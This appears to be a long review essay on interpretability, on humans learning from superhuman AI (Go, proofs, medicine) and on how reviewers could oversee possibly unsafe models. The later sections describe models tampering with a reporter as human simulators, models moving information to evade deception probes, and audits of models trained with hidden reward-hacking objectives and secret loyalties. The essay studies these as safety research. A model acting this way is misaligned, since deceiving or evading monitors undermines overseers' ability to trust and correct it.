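A model may respond to a new word as an instruction without being able to use it as a name for the concept. In a pilot experiment reported in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained new words in two small Qwen models, then tested whether the models could recognise the concept in new answers and compare two answers consistently when the order changed. Words trained only through requests such as "Give me a … answer" failed in 11 of 12 cases. Words trained through questions about the concept, such as whether a given answer contains it, passed in 17 of 18 runs. Hewitt and colleagues mostly used requests, so their models' good descriptions may not be typical. According to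 the Columbia account, nobody yet knows under what conditions self-verbalization works.

Nearly all these experiments concern ideas that people already have, which makes the results easy to check but leaves the original aim untested. Hewitt and colleagues came closest to testing it when they trained a word to mean "good" by Gemma's standards. They sampled several answers to each question, had Gemma score them, and used the highest and lowest scorers as the chosen and rejected answers. Asking for an "extremely good" answer in this sense produced effusive language, and asking for an "extremely not good" one produced a refusal. Gemma scored the two kinds 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5 on average. A reader can learn something about Gemma's taste from this, but the researchers did not test whether anyone did.

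### A model as a teacher

Kim and colleagues propose to use the model itself as the teacher, an approach they call *agentic interpretability*. It has three parts:

- **Proactive help.** The model offers clarifications and suggests what to explore next, without waiting for the right question.
- **Several turns.** Understanding builds up over a conversation, in which either side can return to a point that was unclear.
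- **Mutual mental models.** The model keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands, either implicitly through the conversation or in an explicit record. The user, in turn, forms a picture of how the model works.

They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It finds out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, introduces a concept named "super_chess_37", sets puzzles just beyond the player's current ability, and answers questions about them.

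Kim and colleagues present this as a research direction, and their examples are hypothetical. Chatbots can already hold long conversations and remember what a user has said, but they may still be poor at teaching people how they work. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models often can't explain their own behavior, just as native speakers follow grammar rules they can't state. They hope that a model and a user could work out the explanations together, for instance by trying hypothetical cases. Even without deceiving the user, though, a model could teach a plausible but false account of itself.

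### Testing a lesson that depends on the learner

Researchers can show everyone the same fixed explanation, such as a map of important pixels, and compare the results. In a teaching dialogue, the learner's questions and mistakes determine what the model explains next, so the learner is part of the method. Kim and colleagues call this *human-entangled-in-the-loop*. Two people who start with the same prompt may receive quite different lessons, and so may one person who tries twice. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026), by other researchers, also criticizes this variability, adding that it makes results hard to reproduce and their causes hard to isolate.

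Researchers can deal with part of this problem by randomly assigning people to a teaching dialogue or an ordinary chat of the same length, then giving everyone the same test. The difference between the groups' average scores would measure the value of the teaching method even though no two lessons were alike, but it would not identify which explanation helped.

Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether learners can predict the concept in new examples, such as whether the model would rate an answer as good. If there is no known right answer, researchers can instead measure how well learners do at a task, for example by using a player's chess rating. To save money during development, Kim and colleagues would use language models in place of human learners.

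Using language models as stand-ins for human learners can mislead. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked people and language models to predict how a model would answer a changed version of a question, with and without the model's explanation of its original answer. Explanations helped both groups, but they raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger one's by only 15, partly because the stronger model predicted better without any explanation. The measured value of a lesson therefore depends on which model is used as the learner. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such stand-ins can bypass the explanation entirely.

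Several recent studies with people test parts of the proposal. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) used concept vectors to measure six traits inside a chatbot, including empathy and sycophancy. The study randomly assigned 246 people to see no display of these traits, a fixed display, or one that changed with every turn. Both displays improved people's predictions and judgements of the chatbot's behaviour by about a third of a standard deviation, and the changing display worked better. This is good evidence that people can learn from a model's activations over several turns. But the display did not adapt to the user, and all six traits already had names.

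In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) built a chatbot that comes closer to a teacher who notices confusion. In earlier interviews, nine people studied explanations of a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. When an explanation lacked the information they wanted, participants often invented an answer without realising it. Giving them more explanations, through a dashboard or an ordinary chatbot, did not reliably correct this. The new chatbot detects when a question goes beyond what an explanation can show, tells the user why, and supplies a more suitable explanation. In a study with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognise unsupported conclusions.

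Proactive help has some support too. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, found in a pilot study that lay users of a planning program often struggled to think of questions, so the team added a component that suggests some. But a teacher can also interrupt too often. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) compared language models with 50 people who acted as teachers for a simulated student working through brain teasers, and found that the models helped too readily. Half of the people could step in at any point, and the other half read all of the student's reasoning before deciding whether and when they would have stepped in.

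In the credit and planning studies, the language model explains another program rather than itself. Hong and Roth had models explain their own answers, but in a single text instead of a conversation. None of these experiments combines the three parts of agentic interpretability to teach people a concept they lack. The evidence so far supports some of the parts, but doesn't show whether combining them works better than a good set of examples.

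### Whether models will converge on human concepts anyway

All this effort may be unnecessary if capable models end up with the concepts people already have. Two hypotheses point in that direction.

The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth has developed, is that very different minds should arrive at the same summaries of the world, because most things can be summarised by a few facts that predict how they affect their surroundings. A box of gas, for example, contains far too many molecules to track, but a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure, are enough to predict its effects. The evidence is partly mathematical and partly informal. A child can learn "dog" from a few examples, although countless other categories would fit those examples equally well. The human chess concepts that AlphaZero's network developed on its own also support the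 hypothesis.

Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis* in 2024. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that increasingly capable models converge toward a shared statistical picture of the world, despite differences in design, training data or type of input. One way to test this is to take a photograph and find the ten photographs nearest to it in each of two models' activation spaces. If the two lists share six photographs, the overlap is 60%. The average overlap across many photographs tends to be higher between more capable models.

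Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can score higher on similarity measures simply because of their size. They corrected for this by checking how high the scores would be by chance. Agreement on which items are neighbours survived the correction, but agreement on the distances between them did not, and the apparent convergence of the overall arrangement largely disappeared. They call the remaining agreement on neighbours, a more modest form of convergence, "Aristotelian".

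The dispute is still open. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed in October that global convergence can disappear because the correction is applied to the highest score over all pairs of layers. But *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that, in language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input, not in those that work towards an answer, and was strongest on problems where the models' reasoning failed. Networks with random weights were even more alike than trained ones, so some of the similarity comes from shared design and not from learning about the same world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similar representations do not establish that models have found a single underlying reality.

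Models could converge strongly with each other without converging on human concepts. For example, Gemma and Gemini agree on what a "lack answer" is, but people don't. The natural abstraction hypothesis is a more serious challenge because it also applies to people. But it predicts which concepts a mind will find useful once it has enough experience of the relevant part of the world, and models may have experience that people lack. Entropy is as natural a summary of a gas as temperature, yet physicists had no word for it until Rudolf Clausius coined one in 1865. If the hypothesis is right, people would still have to learn machine-only concepts, but teaching them should be easier because a few good examples may be enough.

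## Whether people learn from stronger machines

People have already spent years working and training with programs that are better than they are at some task. Studies of what they gain from this measure at least four different things:

- *Assisted performance:* people get better results while the machine helps. A Go player who copies a program's moves will win more games.
- *Unaided performance:* people still get better results once the machine is off, perhaps because they have memorised its favourite openings.
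- *Transfer:* people have learned a new concept and can use it in cases that no machine has shown them.
- *Understanding of the machine:* people can predict what the program will do, or explain how it chooses its moves.

The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles did better on new positions without help, so their results measure unaided performance and perhaps transfer. Assisted performance is the easiest outcome to measure, but it can predict the others poorly.

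### After the help is gone

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, the students practised mathematics problems and then took an exam on similar problems without any help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with only their usual course materials, with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, or with a GPT-4 tutor. The tutor's instructions were to offer hints instead of answers, and teachers had given it the correct solutions and common mistakes. The table compares the chatbot and tutor groups with the students who had only their course materials.

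| Help during practice | Score in practice | Score in the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Both tools raised practice scores, but those gains didn't show that students were learning. The tutor more than doubled practice scores and avoided the harm done by the ordinary chatbot, yet it produced no measurable gain in the exam. The experiment can't separate the effect of hints from the effect of accuracy, because the tutor had the solutions and the ordinary chatbot often got the problems wrong. The exam came straight after practice, so the results are weak evidence of what students remembered months later. A current model would make fewer mistakes, but students could still ask it for the answer.

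The best-known evidence on doctors comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland that introduced a tool that marks possible growths on the screen during an examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that experienced doctors did without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

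Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the tool. But the study compared two periods, and other things changed between them. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with the tool, so the doctors may have been busier. Even with the tool, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations in the second period, a lower rate than without it in the first. Since such tools usually raise detection, the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. The study is a good reason to test doctors without the tool from time to time, but how much skill they lost, if any, remains quite uncertain.

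Neither study was designed to teach people a concept that only the machine had. School mathematics consists of ideas people already have, and a box on a screen shows a doctor where to look without explaining what the program responded to.

### Professional Go since AlphaGo

Go players have had a stronger program to learn from, and more time. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) rated more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. A superhuman program estimated the chance of winning after the player's move and after the move it would have chosen. If these chances are 57% and 60%, the player's move was three percentage points worse. The researchers generated 58 billion alternative game patterns to make these comparisons, or about 10,000 per move.

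The professionals' moves improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Novel moves, which nobody had played before in the recorded games, also became more common and more closely associated with good play. A news summary, *AI makes humans better*, reports that the quality index averaged about 0.7 from 2018 to 2021, after declines in some earlier years. It also reports that the share of games containing an innovative strategy rose from 62% in 2016 to 88% in 2018. If the index counts percentage points of winning chances, as the method suggests, 0.7 is small for a single move, but over 30 moves it would add up to about 21 points against an opponent who had not improved.

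Professionals play without a program's help, so this is evidence of unaided performance, on a far larger scale than any experiment could provide. It is weaker evidence of understanding. A player who memorises a program's opening gets a high score because a program also does the scoring, and the first professional to play a memorised move that is absent from the records also gets credit for novelty. The link between novelty and quality could therefore come from players who understood new ideas, players who copied new moves, or both. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs prompted players to abandon traditional strategies and explore. This is plausible, but every professional got access to the programs at about the same time, so there is no comparison group.

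An earlier study of Go players, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), suggests that understanding mattered, because human decisions seem to improve when people can observe an AI's reasoning processes. The timing is consistent with this. AlphaGo's games were public from 2016, but open programs that let players explore any position and see the expected replies arrived from late 2017. However, these programs gave players both reasons and answers, so a player could use them to work out why a move is good or to memorise many more good moves.

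A better test would look at the moves played after a game has left every sequence the players could have memorised. If those moves also improve, the players have probably learned something more general than a list of openings.

### What Lean guarantees about the Unique Games proof

Mathematics in the autumn of 2026 offers a different kind of test, because a computer can verify an AI's proof before anybody understands it. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns puzzles in which every item gets one of a fixed number of colours. Each rule links two items so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other. For example, if item A is red, item B must be blue. When some colouring satisfies every rule, a program can find it easily by trying each colour for one item and following the rules from there.

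The difficulty starts when every colouring breaks a few rules. The conjecture states that for any small ε there is a number of colours at which it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check) to tell apart two kinds of puzzle:

- those in which some colouring satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the rules
- those in which no colouring satisfies more than a share ε.

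With ε = 0.01, these shares are 99% and 1%. The conjecture matters because it implies that, for many optimisation problems, no fast program can do better than the standard approximation methods.

OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026, one of 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Fortnow (2026) points out in *Open No More* that OpenAI's AI had solved fewer than a tenth of the problems it was given. Xie (2026) notes in *What the Machine Invented* that the conjecture it proved came up as a subgoal while the model was working on a different question. The version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, runs to 475 files.

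Lean's core is a small program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. If it accepts a proof, the theorem holds as written in Lean, but that may not be the theorem mathematicians had in mind. A version that said "for some ε" instead of "for any ε" would be far easier to prove, and Lean would still accept the proof. Johan Commelin, who directs the initiative that maintains a large library of Lean proofs, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that human experts have to read the code to rule this out, and that some of OpenAI's formal versions appeared to prove less than the papers claimed.

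This reading is much less work than following the proof, because an expert needs to check only the formal statement and the definitions it depends on, not the proof's thousands of steps. A few careful readers can therefore become confident that the conjecture is true without knowing why it is.

### Who has understood it

The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had so far apparently understood almost none of the proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's model Astra what the central device was meant to do, and it assembled an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper.

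AI also produced the first readable account. Within two weeks, Lance Fortnow had asked Claude for a better-written version, which Gasarch (2026) shared in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*. Gasarch expects people to eventually write enlightening accounts of their own, but warns that this will take time.

Xie's catalogue gives some idea of what people could learn from the AI's proof. Proofs in this field typically encode each possible answer as a long table, add random noise, and then test a few entries. The noise must almost never make a valid table fail the test, but it must expose a table that encodes no answer. In 2018, Barak, Kothari and Steurer proposed a more complicated kind of test, but could not combine it with the other parts of a proof. The AI's proof keeps the simpler kind of test and changes the noise by building a new encoding, which Xie calls a "latent alphabet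 gadget". A theorem that people had already proved then applies without modification.

One person can explain the idea "keep the test and change the noise" to another, but a student who has heard it could hardly reconstruct the proof. The catalogue also does not show that any person has followed the whole argument. An AI did the initial reading of each paper, and the later review checked only selected statements and arguments. Two months after the release, no simplified proof written by people seems to have appeared.

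People can check that a proof is correct without understanding it, even when no AI is involved. In *Reading Messy Proofs*, Fortnow (2026) recalls spending many hours as a graduate student in 1985 checking every step of a manuscript on the switching lemma, a result about simple circuits. When the supervisor asked for the intuition behind the proof, Fortnow could not give any, and really understood the lemma only years later, after finding a different proof with Sophie Laplante. The main difference with the AI proofs is that readers have no author to ask who already has the intuition.

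### Proofs that people have simplified

Mathematicians have got further with some other AI results. The Komlós conjecture says, roughly, that if you have any number of arrows of length at most 1, in any number of dimensions, you can reverse some of them so that no coordinate of their sum exceeds a fixed constant. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) describes what followed the first proof, which AI helped to find:

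1. Akbas and Sra, again with AI help, lowered the constant from about 7.5 to about 6.9 and proved a more general result that also covers a related problem about matrices.
2. Mathematicians noticed that much of the heavy machinery was unnecessary if one did not care about the best constant, and Bandeira published a simplified version.
3. Karingula and Lovett found a proof that needs even less machinery.
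4. Bansal simplified a separate proof that works through an algorithm, and explained how it differs from earlier attempts.

Simplifying a proof is better evidence of understanding than reading it, since people have to know what a part does before leaving it out. But AI can simplify proofs too, so it matters who did the work. Khanna, Putterman and Song published a faster method for the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that they credit AI with the main ideas and say they verified, simplified and clarified the argument themselves.

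*Quantum Advantage for Distributed Symmetry Breaking* (2026) presents a main result that GPT-6 found in a few hours, for around 50 euros. The researchers used AI to understand and simplify the proof, then wrote the paper themselves and kept the AI's files in a separate repository. Writing every argument in one's own words is a reasonable check of understanding, although a paper does not show how much its authors could do without the tools.

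The strongest evidence would be somebody using an idea from an AI proof to solve a new problem. Xie describes one such case. A lemma from an AI proof about circuits with three layers of gates also gives a lower bound on the size of circuits with any fixed number of layers from three upwards. The concept clearly transfers, but AI did the initial work of extracting it from the proof, so it is less clear how much of the learning was human.

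### Knowing how the machine works

Reading a proof teaches people about the theorem but very little about the model that found it. None of the studies of students, doctors or professional Go players measured whether people came to understand the machine. The best evidence on whether people can learn this comes from experiments described earlier, such as the one in which a display of a chatbot's traits helped people predict its behaviour.

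Go also shows how much people can miss. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to exploit the weaknesses of KataGo, a superhuman Go program. It won more than 97% of their games by getting KataGo to misjudge large ring-shaped groups of stones. Professionals had trained with programs like KataGo for years, apparently without noticing this flaw. Once the attacking program had exposed it, strong human players learned the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help. Learning about this flaw in the machine did not make them better at ordinary Go.

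*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared which earlier results AI and human proofs cite in classical geometry, from the construction of an equilateral triangle to the classification of the five regular solids. The citations in different AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to each other as to those in human proofs, and AI and human proofs were more likely to diverge where the proof was more complex. The study also cites findings that AI proofs are wordy and rely more on procedures and algebra than on geometric insight. Mathematicians who know these patterns may find AI proofs easier to read, but the patterns don't describe the model's calculation that produces them.

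### Limits on teaching

Expert time is the most obvious limit. Quanta expects the assessment of OpenAI's October release to take months if not years, and one topologist told the magazine that the field doesn't have the resources to check it all. The Economist's *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) describes many AI-powered proofs as too big for people to digest. If each of the 372 problems occupied three specialists for a month, they would take 93 years of work in total. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October, calls the company's manuscripts "raw research data". The company asked outside experts to organise groups to understand its next three results.

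AI can save some of this time by explaining the difficult steps. Fortnow recommends asking it for help when stuck, but also passes on Noam Nisan's remark that a badly written proof leads to better understanding, because the reader has to work out the details. A reader who asks for an explanation of every difficult step may finish sooner and learn less. The results from the Turkish students suggest the same risk, but nobody seems to have tested this with mathematicians.

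Prior knowledge determines who can learn from a stronger machine. The Unique Games proof relies on earlier work on the conjecture, including a theorem by Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra, so a specialist has to learn only the new parts, while most other mathematicians would have to start with the older literature. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) calls Minzer a leading expert on the conjecture, and few people have that background. Human knowledge also helps the machine. The paper on quantum networks suggests that an earlier result by people was the critical ingredient in GPT-6's discovery.

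The number of new concepts is a problem even for the best-prepared learners. In Xie's catalogue, the AI reader usually picked out up to three candidate ideas per problem. At that rate, the October release would contain about a thousand ideas, although many would be variations on known techniques. Each grandmaster in the AlphaZero study spent about five hours on a few concepts. People will have to choose which concepts are worth learning, and they may need to rely on AI for that advice too.

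Rapid changes in models matter less for what people learn about a subject than for what they learn about a particular model. An idea from the Unique Games proof will remain valid after OpenAI retires the model that found it, and a good Go move stays good. But knowledge of how a particular model behaves can become outdated. KataGo's developers weakened the original attack by training the program on similar positions. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra within the same autumn, so a careful study of how people learn to predict the first model could easily have finished after most users had moved on to the second.

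## What each approach offers when a model may be unsafe

A reviewer deciding whether a company may release a model needs to know how it will behave in untested situations. Constraining the model to named human concepts can help, and so can teaching the reviewer the model's own concepts. But the two approaches support different conclusions, and both become less reliable if training has produced a model that conceals what it is doing.

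### Claims about the interface and claims about the model

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes how a reviewer could use Steerling-8B, the company's language model with a layer of named concepts. If the model writes something harmful, the reviewer looks up which concepts drove the output and which training documents shaped it. The reviewer then suppresses those concepts while the model runs, without retraining it.

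A reviewer can state with confidence how much a concept such as "poisons" added to the logit of a dangerous word. But reviewers usually want to establish that something is absent, for example that the model did not draw on any knowledge of poisons. A score near zero for "poisons" does not show this, because the information could have come through an unnamed concept, the residual, or leakage into the scores of other concepts. The layers below may also have used it in ways nobody can follow. With a short rule list, a reviewer can read every rule and see that none mentions race, although other variables may still correlate with race.

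A reviewer who has learned the model's concepts might recognise plans that no list of human concepts describes. The grandmaster who learned AlphaZero's idea of luring a pawn forward could later recognise that a quiet move, which other players would think wasted, was preparation for a sacrifice. A reviewer of software agents would want to recognise when a harmless-looking change to a file is the first step of a harmful plan.

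A reviewer who has been taught the model's concepts knows only what the lessons covered. If researchers chose the lessons by analysing activations, as in the chess study, they may have missed something by accident. If the model is the teacher, it could leave out a concept that matters for safety, or teach a similar but harmless one instead. An exam on the lessons would not reveal the omission, because it would test only what was taught.

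### The vault with an unreliable camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary building, the SmartVault, to describe a similar problem. The building protects a diamond, and an AI operates its many sensors and actuators. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted footage people would approve. This works even if the actions are too complicated for anyone to follow, but it also favours actions that replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

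To predict the footage correctly, the predictor has to take the tampering into account. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of getting such information out of a model. The obvious method is to add a *reporter*, a part that reads the predictor's internal calculation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. But two quite different reporters would do equally well in training. One is a *direct translator*, which puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms, and the other is a *human simulator*, which works out what a person would believe after watching the footage.

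| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robbery fails | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A robber openly takes the diamond | No diamond | "No" | "No" |
| A robber takes it and tampers with the camera | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

If training includes only cases like the first two rows, both reporters have the same loss, so training does not favour the honest one. Adding cases like the third row can make things worse, because people who watch the footage will label them "yes" and training will then penalise the direct translator for answering correctly.

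The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, invited solutions in early 2022, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in prizes. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, since a human simulator needs only the actions and the footage. The center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A human simulator that is unsure could use the internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the possibilities a person would consider. Its answers would then depend on the state without reporting what the state represents.

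In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved two general results about this problem. First, training may produce a model that simulates the people or programs grading its answers if these graders make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method has no preference among models that perform equally well. Second, if the graders make mistakes during training that follow a pattern a model can learn, every model that performs optimally will simulate the graders.

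The first result shows that training *may* go wrong, but not how often it will. It also does not rule out methods that examine a model's internals or otherwise favour honest models over equally successful ones. But the proofs assume that people and the model divide the world into the same variables. This assumption is false for machine-only concepts, and Friedl and colleagues point out that it may then be hard even to define an honest answer.

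This is a problem for both strategies. The encoder of a concept bottleneck is a kind of reporter. If annotators label "diamond present" by watching footage, the score may come to mean "an annotator would think the diamond is present", and the score will still be right in every case the annotators can judge. Interventions would not help, because a reviewer who sees a diamond on the screen has no reason to correct the score. A model that teaches is also a reporter. If training rewards lessons that people find clear and convincing, it will reward a false lesson that fits the footage as much as a true one.

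Some evidence suggests that internal information can be recovered. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) describes an experiment by Mallen and Belrose, who trained models to make systematic errors whenever the prompt contained "Bob". A linear probe fitted only to activations from prompts without "Bob" could still recover the right answer when "Bob" appeared. The researchers could check the probe because they knew all the right answers, but nobody could check a probe for undetectable tampering this way. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains a model under oversight of varying quality, in the hope that it can then behave as an ideal evaluator would want. This approach has the same problem, since nobody could check whether the model extrapolates honestly beyond the best real evaluator.

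### When training spoils the measure

Suppose a linear probe detects deception by reading the first of two activations. When the model deceives, the activations are (3, 0) and the probe outputs 3. A developer then adds a training penalty for high probe outputs. The model could stop deceiving, but it could also move the information to the second activation. The activations would then be (0, 3) and the probe would output 0, but later layers could still use the information. The developer would have lost a working detector and might believe that the deception was gone.

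Some safety researchers call training on such detectors "the most forbidden technique". Goodfire, a company that wants to use interpretability tools to guide training, concedes in its essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that naive versions fail in exactly this way. Earlier research found a similar weakness in tests of explanations that highlight the important words in a text. These tests measure a model's confidence when it receives only the highlighted words, or only the others. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) exploits how easy these cut-down texts are to tell apart, and concludes that the scores stop being useful once somebody optimises them.

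A more recent example is the *natural language autoencoder*, which consists of two language models. One writes a short text describing an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which is only a proxy for the true and useful description people want. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) that in some early runs the text turned into gibberish while the reconstruction score rose. They prevented this by first training both models on ordinary summaries.

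Even readable descriptions can become less useful with more training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tracked several versions of the method through 500 rounds of training. Scores on all their tests of usefulness improved in the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions got worse at revealing when a book was written and how the model had solved a mathematics problem. Rewarding true claims throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges, so Bazzani and Mossing used that reward only in a short final phase.

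A description can identify an activation without explaining it, as a barcode identifies a product. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related method by Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

In its work on reducing false statements, Goodfire addresses this by running the probe on a frozen copy of the model instead of the model in training. The model in training can no longer evade the probe by moving information to a different activation, because it can affect the frozen copy only through the text it writes. Goodfire reports that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect false statements in the trained model. This is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour,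 and a model could in principle learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy.

Goodfire also suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. Critics want to keep all interpretability tools for testing. One critic, commenting on *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals*, argues that developers who train on behaviour can still check the written reasoning and the activations, while training on activations may leave them nothing to check. The post replies that one kind of tool may survive when another breaks, and that nobody yet has a lie detector reliable enough to serve as the final test. Its greater concern is refitting the probe every 100 steps, which could produce a model that no probe can read. Separate tools are a good safeguard only if they fail in different ways, and two probes fitted to the same examples may well fail together.

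Constraints built into a model's architecture are less exposed to this problem than penalties. If a weight is fixed at zero, training cannot send information through it. If a bottleneck passes only yes-or-no values, the predictor cannot receive a value like 0.91. A penalty only adds to the training loss when the model violates the constraint, and training may find a way to violate it that adds less.

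But an architecture that controls where information flows doesn't determine what that information means. Ten yes-or-no values can distinguish 1,024 cases regardless of their labels, and a penalty, the concept loss, is usually what ties the values to their names. One forum critic of Steerling-8B argued that Guide Labs was training on an interpretability measure, and that the model might look interpretable while its named concepts had no real effect on its decisions. Guide Labs describes the concept layer as an architectural bottleneck that every prediction has to pass through. The company is right that the concepts' contributions are part of the calculation, but the critic's worry still applies to the names, and the model can bypass the named concepts through the residual.

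### Questioning a model while changing it

Kim and colleagues, who proposed using models as teachers, admit that a conversation with a model gives up completeness and may miss important behaviour, particularly if the model is misleading the user. They therefore think direct inspection may be better for high-stakes work, including audits for deception or hidden goals. They argue for teaching partly because most models are still fairly cooperative, so people should learn from them now.

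Kim and colleagues also suggest combining the two in what they call "open-model surgery", which they compare to surgeons talking to a patient during brain surgery to find out what each area does. Researchers would talk to a model while switching off connections, amplifying activations or feeding inputs into a particular circuit, and ask it to explain what had changed. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with evidence the researchers can see for themselves.

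No experiment has tested this proposal, and contradictions would be hard to interpret. An honest model may be unable to explain its own calculation, so it could contradict the evidence as often as a dishonest one. A deceptive model could answer that it doesn't know. Researchers could make the test more informative by including sham interventions that change nothing, and by trying the procedure on models they have trained to deceive. They would need to be careful about how much the model learns about them, since knowing in detail what a reviewer understands would also help it mislead that reviewer.

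### An audit for a planted objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether inspecting activations helps an auditor who does not know what to look for. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by the programs that score AI answers during training. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences, such as by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide why it did so.

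The auditor was another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it did not know the paper that introduced the target. It could talk to the target and, depending on the test, search the training data, use a sparse autoencoder, or read descriptions from a natural language autoencoder. Finding the target's odd habits was not enough, and the auditor succeeded only if it discovered that the target knew these habits exploited errors in the scoring.

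Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time when they had descriptions of the target model's activations. Without the descriptions, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, then found a phrase such as "known reward model biases" in the descriptions.

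The descriptions helped the auditor connect the habits to a single cause, but did not significantly increase the number of habits it found. They didn't help when the auditor could search the part of the training data containing the invented study, because searching for "reward model" found the documents almost immediately. Descriptions of activations from a later layer didn't mention the objective. The grading may also have slightly favoured the new tool, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extended an earlier set of rules to give credit for evidence from the target's internals, which they found the old rules undervalued.

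Audits of other models show that internal access does not always help this much. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret political loyalties. An auditor that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0% without internal access. On one group of targets, tools that read or changed activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On harder targets they often made the auditor worse, and a method that pushed the target's activations towards honesty lowered the overall rate to 22.3%. The study did not include natural language autoencoders. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested them on models with a different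 kind of planted misbehaviour, where an auditor using them scored well above one without internal access.

Planted objectives may also be easier to find than problems that arise on their own. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary conversations. In one case, the model Gemma misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts because two variables were called "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30. The test was to predict whether such an edit would change a model's behaviour. Three tools that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, did not improve predictions over reading the conversation alone. Their output sometimes helped and sometimes misled. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions stated a cause outright for only 0.6% of the edits that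 changed behaviour.

### Capability cost and adoption

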